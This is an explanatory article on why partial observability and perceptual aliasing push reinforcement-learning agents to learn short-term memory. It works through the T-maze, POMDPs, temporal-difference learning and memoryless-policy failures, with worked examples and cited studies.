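# Why partial observability makes agents learn short-term memory, and how they learn what to remember

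## Agents, hidden states and delayed rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where an agent learns to act by trial and error, using a numerical reward instead of examples of correct answers. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a game or a language model that uses tools. Everything it acts on is its environment.

In the simplest problems, an agent can sense everything that matters about its situation, but often it can't. Hasinoff (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State*, gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that has trouble telling one corner of an office from a similar corner down the hall. Such an environment is partially observable, meaning that the agent can't determine the state of the world from what it senses now. Short-term memory is useful because remembering something it sensed a minute ago may resolve the ambiguity.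 But nobody tells the agent which observations are worth keeping, so it has to work that out from rewards that arrive later.

### The T-maze

A small maze shows the difficulty. Each episode, or run from start to finish, begins on a square with a sign that points left or right with equal probability. The agent can see the sign only from this square. It then moves through a corridor of L squares that all look the same to reach a junction. The agent can only move forward until it reaches the junction, where it can turn left or right. Turning the way the sign pointed earns a reward of 1, and turning the other way earns 0. Either turn ends the episode, and no earlier step earns a reward.

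The task has roots in neuroscience. Bakker described the classic reinforcement learning version in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001). His agent can move in all four compass directions, so it also has to learn to walk down the corridor. It gets a reward of 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one or for standing still. The simpler rules above remove the walking, so the turn is the only visible choice.

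Researchers still use variations of the maze. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), the agent learns by copying an expert, and the first observation mixes the cue with an irrelevant texture. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the agent must first go and look at an object to learn which end of the maze is correct.

### States, observations and policies

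The state Sₜ is everything about the environment at step t that affects its future, given the agent's actions. In the T-maze, the state is the square the agent is on and the direction of the sign. The sign's direction remains part of the state after the agent has walked away from the sign, because it still determines which turn is rewarded. With L + 2 squares and two directions, there are 2(L + 2) states, or 24 when L is 10.

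An observation is what the agent senses at one step. This task has only four: sign pointing left, sign pointing right, corridor and junction. With L = 10, twenty different states produce the observation "corridor", an overlap called perceptual aliasing. The agent's history is the sequence of all its observations and actions so far.

States have a property that observations may lack. The Markov property holds when the present state and action predict the next state and reward as well as the entire past does:

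Pr(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, …, S₀, A₀)

Here Aₜ is the action at step t, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows it. Anyone who knows that the agent is at the junction and that the sign pointed left can predict the result of each possible turn, and a record of the walk would not improve that prediction.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for an agent that can see the state. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman define it by a finite set of states that the agent can reliably identify, a finite set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has the same components, but the agent cannot see the state. It adds a set of observations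 and an observation function O(a, s, o), which gives the probability of observing o in state s after taking action a. Hasinoff points out that if the observations always revealed the true state, the POMDP would be an ordinary MDP.

In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) write the same model without the states, since the agent does not know them, and let the next observation and reward depend on the whole history. The two descriptions agree about the T-maze, but the second is closer to the agent's point of view.

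Swapping observations for states in the Markov equation generally breaks it. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, state the failure as an inequality:

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, aₜ) ≠ Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, aₜ, …, o₀, a₀)

In this notation, the reward has the same index as the action that earned it. In the T-maze, the probability of a reward of 1 is ½ given the observation "junction" and the action "left". If we also condition on the first observation of the episode, the probability becomes 1 or 0.

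A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may give each action a probability. A memoryless, or reactive, policy uses only the current observation. A history-based policy may use everything so far, but the history grows with every step, so most agents condense it. The memory state is what the agent carries from one step to the next and uses along with its current observation. Tao and colleagues write it as mₜ = μ(oₜ, aₜ, mₜ₋₁), where the new memory state depends on the latest observation and action and on the old memory state. One bit of memory is enough for the T-maze. An agent that already knows the transition and observation functions could carry a belief state, which gives a probability for each hidden state, but a learner usually starts without that knowledge.

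### Returns, values and how agents learn them

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In the T-maze, the reward comes after L + 1 forward moves and a turn, so a successful run has a return of γᴸ⁺¹ from the start square. With L = 10 and γ = 0.9, the return is about 0.31.

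The value of a state under a given policy is the agent's expected return from that state: V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]. Suppose a copy of the sign hangs over every square, so that the agent sees the state. If it always turns correctly, the value is 1 at the junction, γ on the last corridor square, γ² on the square before that, and so on back to γᴸ⁺¹ at the start. A learner must estimate these values from its runs.

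The obvious method is to wait until the episode ends and then nudge each estimate towards the return that followed. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton (1988) presented in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, does not wait. After every step it applies the update

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

where α is a small step size. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, δₜ: the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, made of the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Updating one value estimate from the next in this way is bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn in the middle of an episode. It also relies on the next estimate to stand in for the whole remaining future, which is reasonable when that estimate belongs to a state. When it belongs to an observation that many states share,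 it may be an average over quite different futures.

Bootstrapping is slow to carry the effect of a reward back to earlier squares. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, with L = 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and the agent turns correctly on every run with the sign pointing left. The first run changes only the junction's estimate, from 0 to 0.5. The second raises the estimate for the last corridor square to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Each further run reaches one square further back, and the start square's estimate first changes on the twelfth run.

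For choosing actions it helps to have a value for each action in each state, Q(s, a). Christopher Watkins introduced the best-known way to learn these, Q-learning, in his Cambridge thesis *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). The update is

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

The update has the same form as before, except that the estimate for the next state is now the value of the best action there. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q but sometimes tries another, because it can't learn about actions it never takes. In the T-maze with the visible sign, Q for "left" at the junction goes to 1 on left-sign runs and to 0 on right-sign runs, and the agent soon chooses correctly every time.

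An eligibility trace speeds up the backward movement. It attaches to each state a number e(s) that records how recently the agent was there. At every step all the traces shrink by the factor γλ, the current state's trace goes up by 1, and every state then takes a share of the latest error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδₜe(s)

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the traces of earlier states vanish at once, so only the current state's value is updated, as in the one-step rule. At λ = 1, the traces fade only through discounting, and the updates from a visit to a state at time t add up to α times the sum δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …. Each intermediate estimate appears in this sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the estimates stay fixed during the episode, these terms cancel and the sum equals Gₜ − V(Sₜ), so the update moves the state's value toward the full return without bootstrapping.

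Values of λ between 0 and 1 give a mixture of the two extremes. On the first successful run in the example above, the start square receives none of the final error at λ = 0, a share of 0.72¹¹ (about 0.027) at λ = 0.8, and a share of 0.31 at λ = 1. The same method works for Q, with a trace for each pair of state and action.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, making actions that preceded high returns more probable. Many also learn a value function to reduce noise. The policy or value function is now usually a neural network, and two designs give it access to the past. A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its memory state, from step to step and learns how to update it. A basic transformer instead looks back over a window of earlier inputs and learns which of them to use.

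### Credit for an act of remembering

All of these methods address the temporal credit assignment problem, which is to work out which earlier choices deserve credit or blame for a later reward. A chess player who loses after sixty moves knows the result but not which move was the mistake. Ni and colleagues trace this backward-looking formulation to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and to Sutton's dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as associating actions with their long-term consequences.

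By this standard, the T-maze with a visible sign is hardly a problem. The only real choice is the turn, and its reward follows immediately. When the sign is hidden again, the turn is still the agent's last action before the reward, but its success now depends on whether the agent stored the sign's direction L + 1 steps earlier. Storing the direction is a choice made inside the agent rather than one of the environment's actions, and this memory write changes neither the next square nor the next reward.

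In *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, Tavakoli distinguishes temporal credit assignment from structural credit assignment, which divides credit for an action's outcome among the internal decisions that may have contributed to it. Writing to memory raises both problems because it is an internal decision made some time before the outcome.

A little arithmetic shows how the write and the turn depend on each other. Let k be the probability that the agent still holds the sign's direction when it reaches the junction, and u the probability that it then turns the way its memory indicates. In every other case it turns at random. The expected reward is

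ku × 1 + (1 − ku) × ½ = ½ + ku/2

If u is 0, raising k changes nothing because the agent ignores the cue it kept, and if k is 0, raising u changes nothing because there is no cue in memory to follow. The benefit of improving either skill is proportional to how far the agent has already learned the other. With u at 0.1, runs on which the agent kept the cue earn 0.55 on average and the rest earn 0.50. Since any single run earns 0 or 1, it takes about 200 runs of each kind for that gap to equal one standard error.

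A longer corridor makes this worse. The agent has to store the cue on the start square and then keep it unchanged on each of L corridor squares, and a single overwrite is enough to lose it. The agent gets no reward for getting any one of these L + 1 steps right by itself. If an untrained agent gets each step right with probability ½, then k is (½)ᴸ⁺¹, which is 1 in 2,048 for L = 10.

An eligibility trace can carry credit back across that gap, but it cannot stand in for the missing memory. The trace belongs to the learning rule. It records where the agent has been so that a later reward can change the right estimates, and the policy never consults it when choosing a turn. An agent with long traces and a memoryless policy could credit the start square for every success and still have no idea at the junction which way the sign pointed. Ni and colleagues call memory and credit assignment distinct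 but "loosely intertwined", since future rewards determine which parts of the history are worth remembering. (They also distinguish a passive T-maze, where the cue is in view at the start as it is here, from an active one, where the agent must go and fetch it.)

For Bakker, the difficulty is discovering the correlation between a piece of information and the later moment when it becomes relevant, with distracting observations and actions in between. In his version of the maze, the agent cannot practise on shorter gaps first and actually begins with longer ones. Until it learns to walk straight down the corridor, it wanders, so it reaches the junction many more than L steps after the sign, and after a different sequence of moves in every episode.

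## Perceptual aliasing: one observation, several states

The term perceptual aliasing comes from research on robots that choose where to look. Whitehead and Ballard introduced it in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (1990), where they observed that such a robot's internal picture is often the same for different states of the world. They developed the idea in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991), using a simulated robot that handles coloured blocks.

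The robot faces a pile of red, green and blue blocks on a conveyor belt and earns a reward of 5,000 for picking up a green one. It sees only part of the pile and has two markers, which work like pointing fingers. The action marker picks out the block to grasp or the place to put one down, and the attention marker only gathers information. For each marked object, the robot senses the colour, the shape, the number of blocks stacked above, and whether the object is on the table or in its hand. These readings and a few general facts, such as whether anything green is in view, make up a 20-bit input. Eight of the robot's 14 actions are "overt", meaning they grasp or place a block or move the action marker. The other six move only the attention marker.

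The input therefore depends on the markers as well as the blocks. Two different piles produce the same 20 bits if the markers rest on similar blocks in each, and a single pile produces different bits when the attention marker moves from a blue block to the green one. Whitehead and Ballard called both effects perceptual aliasing. Crook (2006) notes in *Learning in a State of Confusion* that by 1992 Whitehead was using the term only for the undesirable case, in which one internal state represents situations that differ in ways that matter for the task.

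Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, also used the term narrowly, for situations that look the same but require different responses. The example is a robot that can see only forward and must decide whether to back up. The right choice depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, which it can't see. The narrow sense is still in use, for instance in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026). By Chrisman's definition, the corridor of the T-maze isn't aliased, since walking forward is right on every square. The broad definition covers any different states with the same observation, whether or not the overlap does harm, so it includes the corridor.

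### When the overlap matters

How much aliasing harms the agent depends on whether the confused states have the same best action and whether they have the same value, assuming the agent acts optimally from then on. Zatuchna and Bagnall sort the squares of grid mazes this way in *Learning Mazes with Aliasing States*. The T-maze can illustrate each case, again with L = 10 and γ = 0.9.

Suppose first that each corridor square shows its number. The observation "square 5" still covers two states, one for each direction of the sign. The best action in both is to walk forward, and both have a value of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Confusing them doesn't harm the agent's choice of next move, and it even helps, because what the agent learns about square 5 on left-sign runs also holds on right-sign runs.

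Without the numbers, "corridor" covers squares whose values range from 0.35 to 0.9. The best action is still the same in every square, but no single value estimate is right for all of them. This doesn't affect an agent that only follows a good policy, but it may harm learning in an agent that bootstraps, because the agent uses these estimates to judge the actions that led to those squares.

At the junction, both states are worth 1 to an agent that can see the sign, but the best action is a left turn in one and a right turn in the other.

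Zatuchna and Bagnall measured how different kinds of overlap affect learning. They trained a Q-learner that could sense only the surrounding squares, then divided its average number of steps to the food by the optimal number. The ratio was below 10 in mazes where look-alike squares lay at different distances from the food but required the same action. When look-alike squares conflicted, meaning they required different actions, and lay at different distances, most mazes had ratios between 10 and 150. Every maze above 150 contained conflicting squares at the same distance. A likely reason is that equal distances make the average rewards equal. At the T-maze junction, for example, each turn has an average reward of ½, so the learner has no basis for preferring either. The presence of look-alike squares alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Two of the mazes contain them and have nearly the same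 average distance to food (2.27 and 2.33 steps), yet the ratio is 1 in one maze and 251 in the other.

Whitehead and Ballard had already drawn the line between good and bad overlaps with a pair of definitions. They call a state together with an action a decision. An internal decision (s′, a′), made of an input and a command, may represent several actual decisions (s, a) in the world. It is consistent if all of these have the same optimal value, so that for some number k

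Q*(s, a) = k for every (s, a) that (s′, a′) represents.

An internal state s′ is consistent if it has a consistent decision whose command produces the optimal action in every world state that s′ represents.

"Square 5" passes because walking forward is optimal and worth 0.53 whichever way the sign pointed. "Corridor" fails only because its states differ in value. "Junction" fails because "left" is worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and because neither turn is optimal in both. The definition is stricter than Chrisman's, under which "corridor" would pass. Whitehead and Ballard required equal values because, in an eight-state example of theirs, unequal values alone led a Q-learner away from the optimal policy, although Crook later found conditions under which it could learn that policy.

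A memoryless agent can sometimes act acceptably even when states that look the same have different best actions. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives an exact condition for choosing a valid action in every state, which is a weaker goal than choosing the best one. Let C(s) be the set of valid actions in state s. A deterministic memoryless policy can succeed everywhere if and only if, for each observation, the sets C(s) of all the states that produce it share at least one action. If they share an action, the policy can use it. Conversely, if a policy succeeds everywhere, the action it gives for an observation must be valid in every state that produces that observation, so the sets share that action. For Chrisman's robot, turning round to check might be acceptable whether or not the charger is there. At the T-maze junction, no action is valid in both states.

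Even when aliasing is harmless for the current choice, an agent may need to remember what distinguishes the aliased states, because they can lead to states that require different actions. An agent on square 5 doesn't need to see the sign, but if it also forgets the sign, it won't know which way to turn at the junction. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) merges hidden states that have the same optimal value and the same optimal actions for every number of steps remaining. Even this strict criterion would merge the two versions of square 5.

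### Aliasing and other kinds of uncertainty

To an agent that can't see the state, an aliased world looks random. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a set of modified Atari games for testing agents under uncertainty, separate the two sources of variation with a formula. Given an observation o and an action a, the variance of the next state s′ is

Var[s′ | o, a] = E[Var(s′ | s, a)] + Var(E[s′ | s, a])

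where the outer expectation and variance run over the states s that the agent might be in, given o. The first term is true randomness, which remains even when the state is known. The second comes from aliasing.

The same split works for rewards. At the junction, "left" earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, a variance of ¼. Once the state is known the reward is certain, so the first term is 0 and aliasing accounts for the whole ¼. Remembering the sign therefore removes all the uncertainty. If a coin toss decided the reward instead, the first term would be ¼ and the second 0, so remembering the sign would not reduce the uncertainty.

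Brafman and Shani, in *Resolving Perceptual Aliasing In The Presence Of Noisy Sensors*, describe sensor noise as different observations in the same state, which is closer to the reverse of aliasing. They simulated an agent with four wall sensors and varied the sensors' accuracy. With perfect sensors, a method that tells identical-looking squares apart by the agent's recent history earned an average reward of 1.56 in one maze. When each sensor was right 85% of the time, so that all four were right only 52% of the time, its reward fell to 0.47, while a version that allowed for misreadings earned 0.87. Memory that resolves aliasing can therefore still work poorly with noisy sensors. Noise also creates aliasing when two states can produce the same misreading.

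A changing environment poses a different problem from aliasing. The rules of an aliased maze stay fixed, and Zatuchna and Bagnall point out that better perception would turn it into an ordinary Markov decision process. If the maze's walls move over time, perceiving the present squares better is not enough to do this. The distinction depends on what counts as part of the state. If a hidden switch moves the walls, a designer can include the switch in the state, and the problem becomes one of aliasing. Change also makes memory less reliable, since a remembered object may no longer be there. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their environments, lists such stale information as a separate failure from forgetting too soon.

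Finally, in state abstraction, a designer or learning program deliberately groups states to make the problem smaller. This grouping can have exactly the same effect as aliasing, which is why Whitehead and Ballard called aliasing "a blessing or a curse". The two differ in where information is lost. If the agent discarded a detail that its sensors supplied, it can restore the detail by using a finer description, but if the sensors never supplied it, the agent needs another observation or a memory.

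Hiding information from an agent sometimes makes little difference to its performance. When Barsainyan and colleagues hid the score and clock in the game Boxing, an agent called DreamerV3 had an average return of 86.9, compared with 84.2 when both were visible. Three training runs per version are too few to establish that hiding them helped, but it clearly did no great harm.

### Where aliasing comes from

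Narrow sensors are the obvious cause of perceptual aliasing. Brafman and Shani's agent senses only the walls next to it, so any two squares with the same walls look alike. A robot with sharper sensors may still face aliasing if it has to choose where to point them. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) gives AI agents a task of this kind, in which a hidden image stays fixed and the agent chooses where to observe next.

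A complete picture can also be insufficient, because it doesn't show movement. A single frame of an Atari game shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so two states with opposite velocities can give identical frames. Many programs therefore combine four frames into one observation, which acts as a very short, fixed memory.

The remaining cause is the learner itself. A program that can't store a separate value for every input must let similar inputs share one, which can merge situations its sensors distinguish. Whitehead and Ballard cite work by John Grefenstette, who found this problem in a system of learned rules. A rule general enough to match several world states received an average of their returns, and the system failed to learn the optimal strategy. Under Zatuchna and Bagnall's classification, such generalisation should help if the merged squares share both direction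 and distance to the food, have mixed effects if they share only the direction, and do harm if the directions differ.

### People with ambiguous cues

Aliasing comes in degrees, since an observation may cover two states or ten. Zaval and Gureckis (2010), in *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning*, tested how the degree affects people. Their participants played "Farming on Mars", a game in which they chose between two robots 500 times to produce as much oxygen as possible. One robot always paid 10 points more on the spot. Both payoffs, however, rose by about 8 points for each time the participant had chosen the *other* robot in the last nine trials. Always taking the better immediate offer led to 40 points a trial, and always refusing it led to 100. (The printed formulas attach the payoffs to the opposite robots, which contradicts the paper's own description of the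 game.)

The experimenters treated the number of far-sighted choices in the last nine trials, from 0 to 9, as the state. They showed it to 180 participants with different degrees of ambiguity:

| Display | Participants | States per light |
|---|---|---|
| No lights | 44 | no cue |
| Two lights | 45 | 5 |
| Five lights | 45 | 2 |
| Ten lights | 46 | 1 |

People with ten lights made the far-sighted choice significantly more often than those with five or two. But the group with no lights did almost as well as the group with ten, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.06). Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found a clearer advantage for unambiguous cues. The five-light group did not outperform the two-light group, and it was the only group that did no better than chance.

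The five lights formed a circle, and the active light went around it twice as the state rose from lowest to highest, so each light stood for one poor state and one good one. Zaval and Gureckis suspected that this looping had confused people. In a second experiment, 40 new participants saw either the same display or one where neighbouring states shared a light and the active light went around the circle only once. Participants made the far-sighted choice 52% of the time with the double loop and 54% with the single one, and the difference was not significant.

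Among people who had lights, unambiguous ones helped, but the results don't show that more aliasing always makes learning worse. People without lights still had their memories and the payoffs they had just seen, and ambiguous lights may have been worse than none because people relied on them. Even ten lights left some aliasing, because the next count depends on which choice is about to drop out of the nine-trial window, and the lights didn't show the order of past choices.

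### Looking again

Whitehead and Ballard's own remedy for aliasing was to have the robot look again. Their definition of aliasing also covers one world state producing several inputs. Some of those inputs may be more informative than others, and the robot can learn to seek them out. In the blocks task, a robot attending to a blue block can't tell how many blocks cover the green one, but when it attends to the green block, its input includes that number.

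After every overt action, the robot runs a perceptual cycle in which it moves its attention marker four times and keeps a list of the inputs it gets, up to five in all. It then compares the estimated value of every overt action under every input on the list and usually takes the action with the highest value, but one time in ten it acts at random.

The robot then assigns most of the responsibility to one input, the "lion", which is the input that gave the highest estimate for the action the robot took. It calculates the lion's temporal-difference error, using the highest estimate among all the inputs from the next perceptual cycle as the value of the next state. If the error is zero or positive, the robot updates the lion's estimate by the ordinary Q-learning rule. If the error is negative, the estimate was too high, and the robot resets it to zero. The estimates for the other inputs on the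 list change more slowly, in proportion to the lion's error.

To see why this works, suppose γ = 0.9 and one input covers two states, one a single action from the reward and the other three actions away. The same command is best in both states, and it is worth 5,000 in the near one and 4,050 in the far one. Successes in the near state might raise the shared estimate to 4,500. The next time the robot is in the far state, the error is 4,050 − 4,500 = −450, and the estimate drops to zero. If an input covers only states three actions away, its estimate can climb to 4,050 and stay there. The robot also learns values for its marker movements from the inputs they lead to, so it comes to prefer looking at the informative block.

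Whitehead and Ballard ran the program 200 times, with 1,000 random piles of four blocks in each run and a limit of 30 overt actions per pile. At first the robot nearly always ran out of time. It eventually averaged just under 12 actions per pile, about 25% more than the optimal number. It learned the easy piles first, improving at once when the green block was uncovered. When three blocks were on top of the green one, the robot took 70 to 80 piles to show any improvement, and it still failed on about a tenth of these piles at the end.

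The method depends on two strong assumptions. Every world state must have at least one consistent input for the robot to find, and the world must be deterministic. If rewards vary by chance, the robot will sometimes receive less than the estimate for even a perfect input, and the lion rule will erase that estimate. Earlier states can then lose their estimates too, because those now look too high. Whitehead and Ballard suggested tolerating small errors or cutting estimates only slightly, but they had not tested either change.

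Crook questioned whether looking needs special treatment. Moving to a new place also changes what a robot can see, so the line between perceptual and overt actions is artificial. His agents used the same learning rule to choose when to look and how to move. They more often learned policies that reliably reached the goal than agents using the lion algorithm did.

Both approaches still need a single view that contains enough information to act on. Whitehead and Ballard give the example of stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". A robot with four markers can check only four of the nine letters at a time, so it would have to combine several looks. The agents in *MNIST-PRO* must do the same. They update an internal state with each new observation and its location, which is a form of memory.

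Sometimes the information an agent needs is no longer observable. Whitehead and Ballard acknowledged that their robot could not learn tasks that require short-term memory, such as driving a bus. A driver who hears a passenger ring the bell has to remember it until the next stop, because looking around the bus won't show that it rang.

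## Why an agent without memory fails

The bus driver's need for memory is an instance of a general argument with four premises:

1. Two states give the agent the same observation.
2. The best action differs between them.
3. The agent's history shows which of the two it is in.
4. The agent can't get round the problem by acting, for instance by looking again, leaving itself a mark or taking a route that avoids both states.

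If all four conditions are true, and both states come up often enough to matter, an agent that uses its history can get more reward than any agent that uses only its current observation. All four are true at the T-maze junction. Changing the maze to make one of them false shows what that condition contributes.

### Testing the premises

Observations can vary widely without making any two states look alike. Suppose the junction's walls are a random shade of red if the sign pointed left and a random shade of blue if it pointed right. The agent may never see the same shade twice, but each shade goes with only one direction, so the agent doesn't need to remember the sign.

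The corridor squares do look alike, but walking forward is right on all of them, so confusing them costs nothing at that moment. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, give an exact condition. Let h be the agent's history. They compare the expected cost of the best single action given h with the expected cost if the agent could see the state before choosing. The difference, D(h), is a loss that no cleverer use of h can avoid. It is zero if and only if one action is best in every state that h leaves possible (ignoring states with probability zero). When there are two actions,

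D(h) = ½( E|δ(S)| − |E δ(S)| )

where S is the hidden state, δ(S) is the cost of one action minus the cost of the other, and the expectations run over the states that h leaves possible. If the same action is best in all of them, δ never changes sign, so the two terms are equal and the loss is zero.

The same algebra applies to any information the agent has, including a single observation. At the T-maze junction, let the cost be the reward the agent misses, so that δ is −1 or +1 depending on the sign. If the sign is equally likely to point either way, an agent that sees only the junction has E|δ| = 1 and E δ = 0, so it loses ½ on average. An agent that remembers the sign loses nothing. Memory matters less when one direction is more likely. If the sign points left 90% of the time, the average loss without memory is 0.1, because always turning left is correct nine times out of ten.

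Memory doesn't help if the sign is removed and a hidden coin toss, made as the agent enters the junction, decides which turn earns the reward. The two states still look alike and require different turns, but nothing in the agent's history predicts the toss. The loss is ½ whether the agent remembers everything or nothing. If one toss decided several turns in a row, however, the first reward would reveal the result, and remembering it would help the agent on later turns.

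Whitehead and Ballard's robot often managed to act without memory by looking at the green block again. An agent can also store information in its environment. Suppose the T-maze corridor has two lanes and the agent can always see which lane it is in. It can take the left lane if the sign points left and the right lane otherwise, then turn in the direction that matches its lane at the junction. This policy uses only the current observation, because the agent's position stores the sign's direction.

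### Checking whether memory would help

In a small maze it is obvious whether the history contains the missing information, but in larger tasks researchers have to test this by experiment. Tao and colleagues call a task memory-improvable if an agent with more information about the state performs better than one with less, when the learning algorithm, network size and other settings are roughly equal. An agent with memory should then be able to make up some of the difference in performance.

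In one-player Battleship, an agent fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. In the hardest version, it learns only whether its last shot hit, so it has to remember where it has already fired. In the "perfect memory" version, it sees a grid of all its past hits and misses. A fully observable version also shows the ships. By remembering its shots and their results, an agent in the hardest version can do as well as one that sees the grid of past results, but not as well as one that sees the ships, because past shots don't reveal where all the remaining ships are.

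The choice of better-informed agent for the comparison therefore matters. In the coin-toss maze, an agent that could see the coin would earn 1 and one that couldn't would earn ½, so the maze would count as memory-improvable under the general definition even though memory is useless there. Tao and colleagues avoid this problem in Battleship by setting the ceiling at the average score of a strategy that calculates the best shot from the results so far.

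As a more direct check, they also trained agents with memory. They tested three such methods on the tasks in their benchmark, with 30 training runs per method. All three did better than an agent with observations alone and worse than the better-informed agent. The histories in these tasks therefore contain information that current methods can partly use.

A better score alone is weaker evidence that memory recovered the hidden information. In one popular set of tests, simulated bodies learn to move while the experimenter hides either their positions or their velocities. Recurrent agents with some readings missing outperformed memoryless agents with all of them more often than not, for example when an ant or a two-legged walker had only position readings. The type of network evidently mattered more than the missing information. Tao and colleagues kept only two of these tasks, a walker and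 a "half-cheetah" with velocity readings alone, where extra information raised the score.

Other settings can have a similar effect. In a maze task, the agent generally performed better when it trained on more copies of the maze in parallel, even with the same total experience. Tao and colleagues therefore fixed such settings for each task before comparing methods. They also left out tests of storage alone, such as repeating a shuffled pack of 52 cards in reverse order.

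### When every memoryless policy is poor

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed how much an agent can lose by confusing just two states. In their example, the agent has two actions, A, which is right in one state, and B, which is right in the other. The right action earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action earns −R and leaves the agent where it is. So after either action, the agent is in the state where the other action is right.

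With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Policy | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| See the state and act correctly | 1, 1, 1, … | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Alternate A and B, unlucky start | −1, 1, 1, … | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Flip a coin at every step | 0 on average | 0 |
| Repeat one action, lucky start | 1, −1, −1, … | 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 |

The alternating agent needs only one bit of memory, to record its last action, and it never has to work out which state it is in. It makes at most one mistake, on the first step, whereas an agent that repeats one action makes at most one correct choice.

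Singh and colleagues concluded that confusing two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. An agent that sees the state gets a return at least 2γR/(1 − γ) higher than one that always repeats the same action. This gap is 18 here and grows with R. Its size is partly a matter of units, since multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every return by ten. The order of the policies is more informative, and it is the same for any positive R as long as γ is above ½.

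An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but here randomising beats any fixed choice. If the agent takes A with probability p at every step, its average reward from the second step onward is −(2p − 1)²R. This is −R when the agent always repeats one action, and reaches its maximum of 0 when the agent flips a fair coin (p = ½).

Hidden states also make it harder to define the best policy. In an MDP, a single policy can give every state its highest possible value. Singh and colleagues gave an example with hidden states where raising the value of one observation lowers the value of another. A learner then needs an overall measure, such as average reward per step.

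In *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan used that measure in a method for learning random policies. The agent records the rewards that follow each choice and estimates which actions do better than average for each observation. It then makes those actions slightly more probable. They proved that if the changes are small enough, the average reward rises until the method reaches a local maximum. A better policy may still exist, but small improvements can't reach it.

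Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a variation of the method. In the two-state problem, their program first chose one action 90% of the time and ended close to an even split. They also simulated a queue where the agent had to send each arriving job to one of three servers, seeing only the job's type. Each server was fastest at a different type. The best fixed policy sent every job to its fastest server and placed 87% of jobs. It failed to place the other 13% because the agent couldn't see when a server was full. The learned policy sent about a quarter of the most common type to a slower server and placed 95%.

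### When learning misses a good memoryless policy

A memoryless agent can also fail when the best policy needs no memory. Whitehead and Ballard showed this with a corridor of seven states, numbered 0 to 6, followed by a goal state. The agent can step left or right, and it receives a reward of 5,000 when it reaches the goal. Stepping right is always best. States 2 and 5 are the only ones that look the same to the agent.

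Suppose that γ = 0.8 and the agent starts every run in state 0 and always steps right. The true values and the estimates that two kinds of learning would reach are:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1,311 | 1,638 | 2,048 | 2,560 | 3,200 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| One-step updates | 1,720 | 2,151 | 2,688 | 1,720 | 2,151 | 2,688 | 5,000 |
| Full returns | 1,311 | 1,638 | 3,024 | 2,560 | 3,200 | 3,024 | 5,000 |

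The one-step figures come from a short calculation. Let V be the estimate that states 2 and 5 share. Each update from state 5 pulls V toward 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000. Each update from state 2 pulls it toward 0.8 times the estimate for state 3. That estimate is in turn 0.8 times the estimate for state 4, which is 0.8 times V, because the observation after state 4 is the shared one. The agent passes through states 2 and 5 equally often, so the estimates settle when

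V = ½ × 4,000 + ½ × 0.8³ × V

which gives V = 2,000/0.744, or about 2,688.

When the agent chooses its own actions, it turns back at state 3 because its estimate is 2,688 for the left and 2,151 for the right. It makes this mistake even though it recognises state 3 perfectly. The estimate on the left is high because states 2 and 5 produce the same observation, and state 5 is two steps from the goal. But stepping left from state 3 always leads to state 2.

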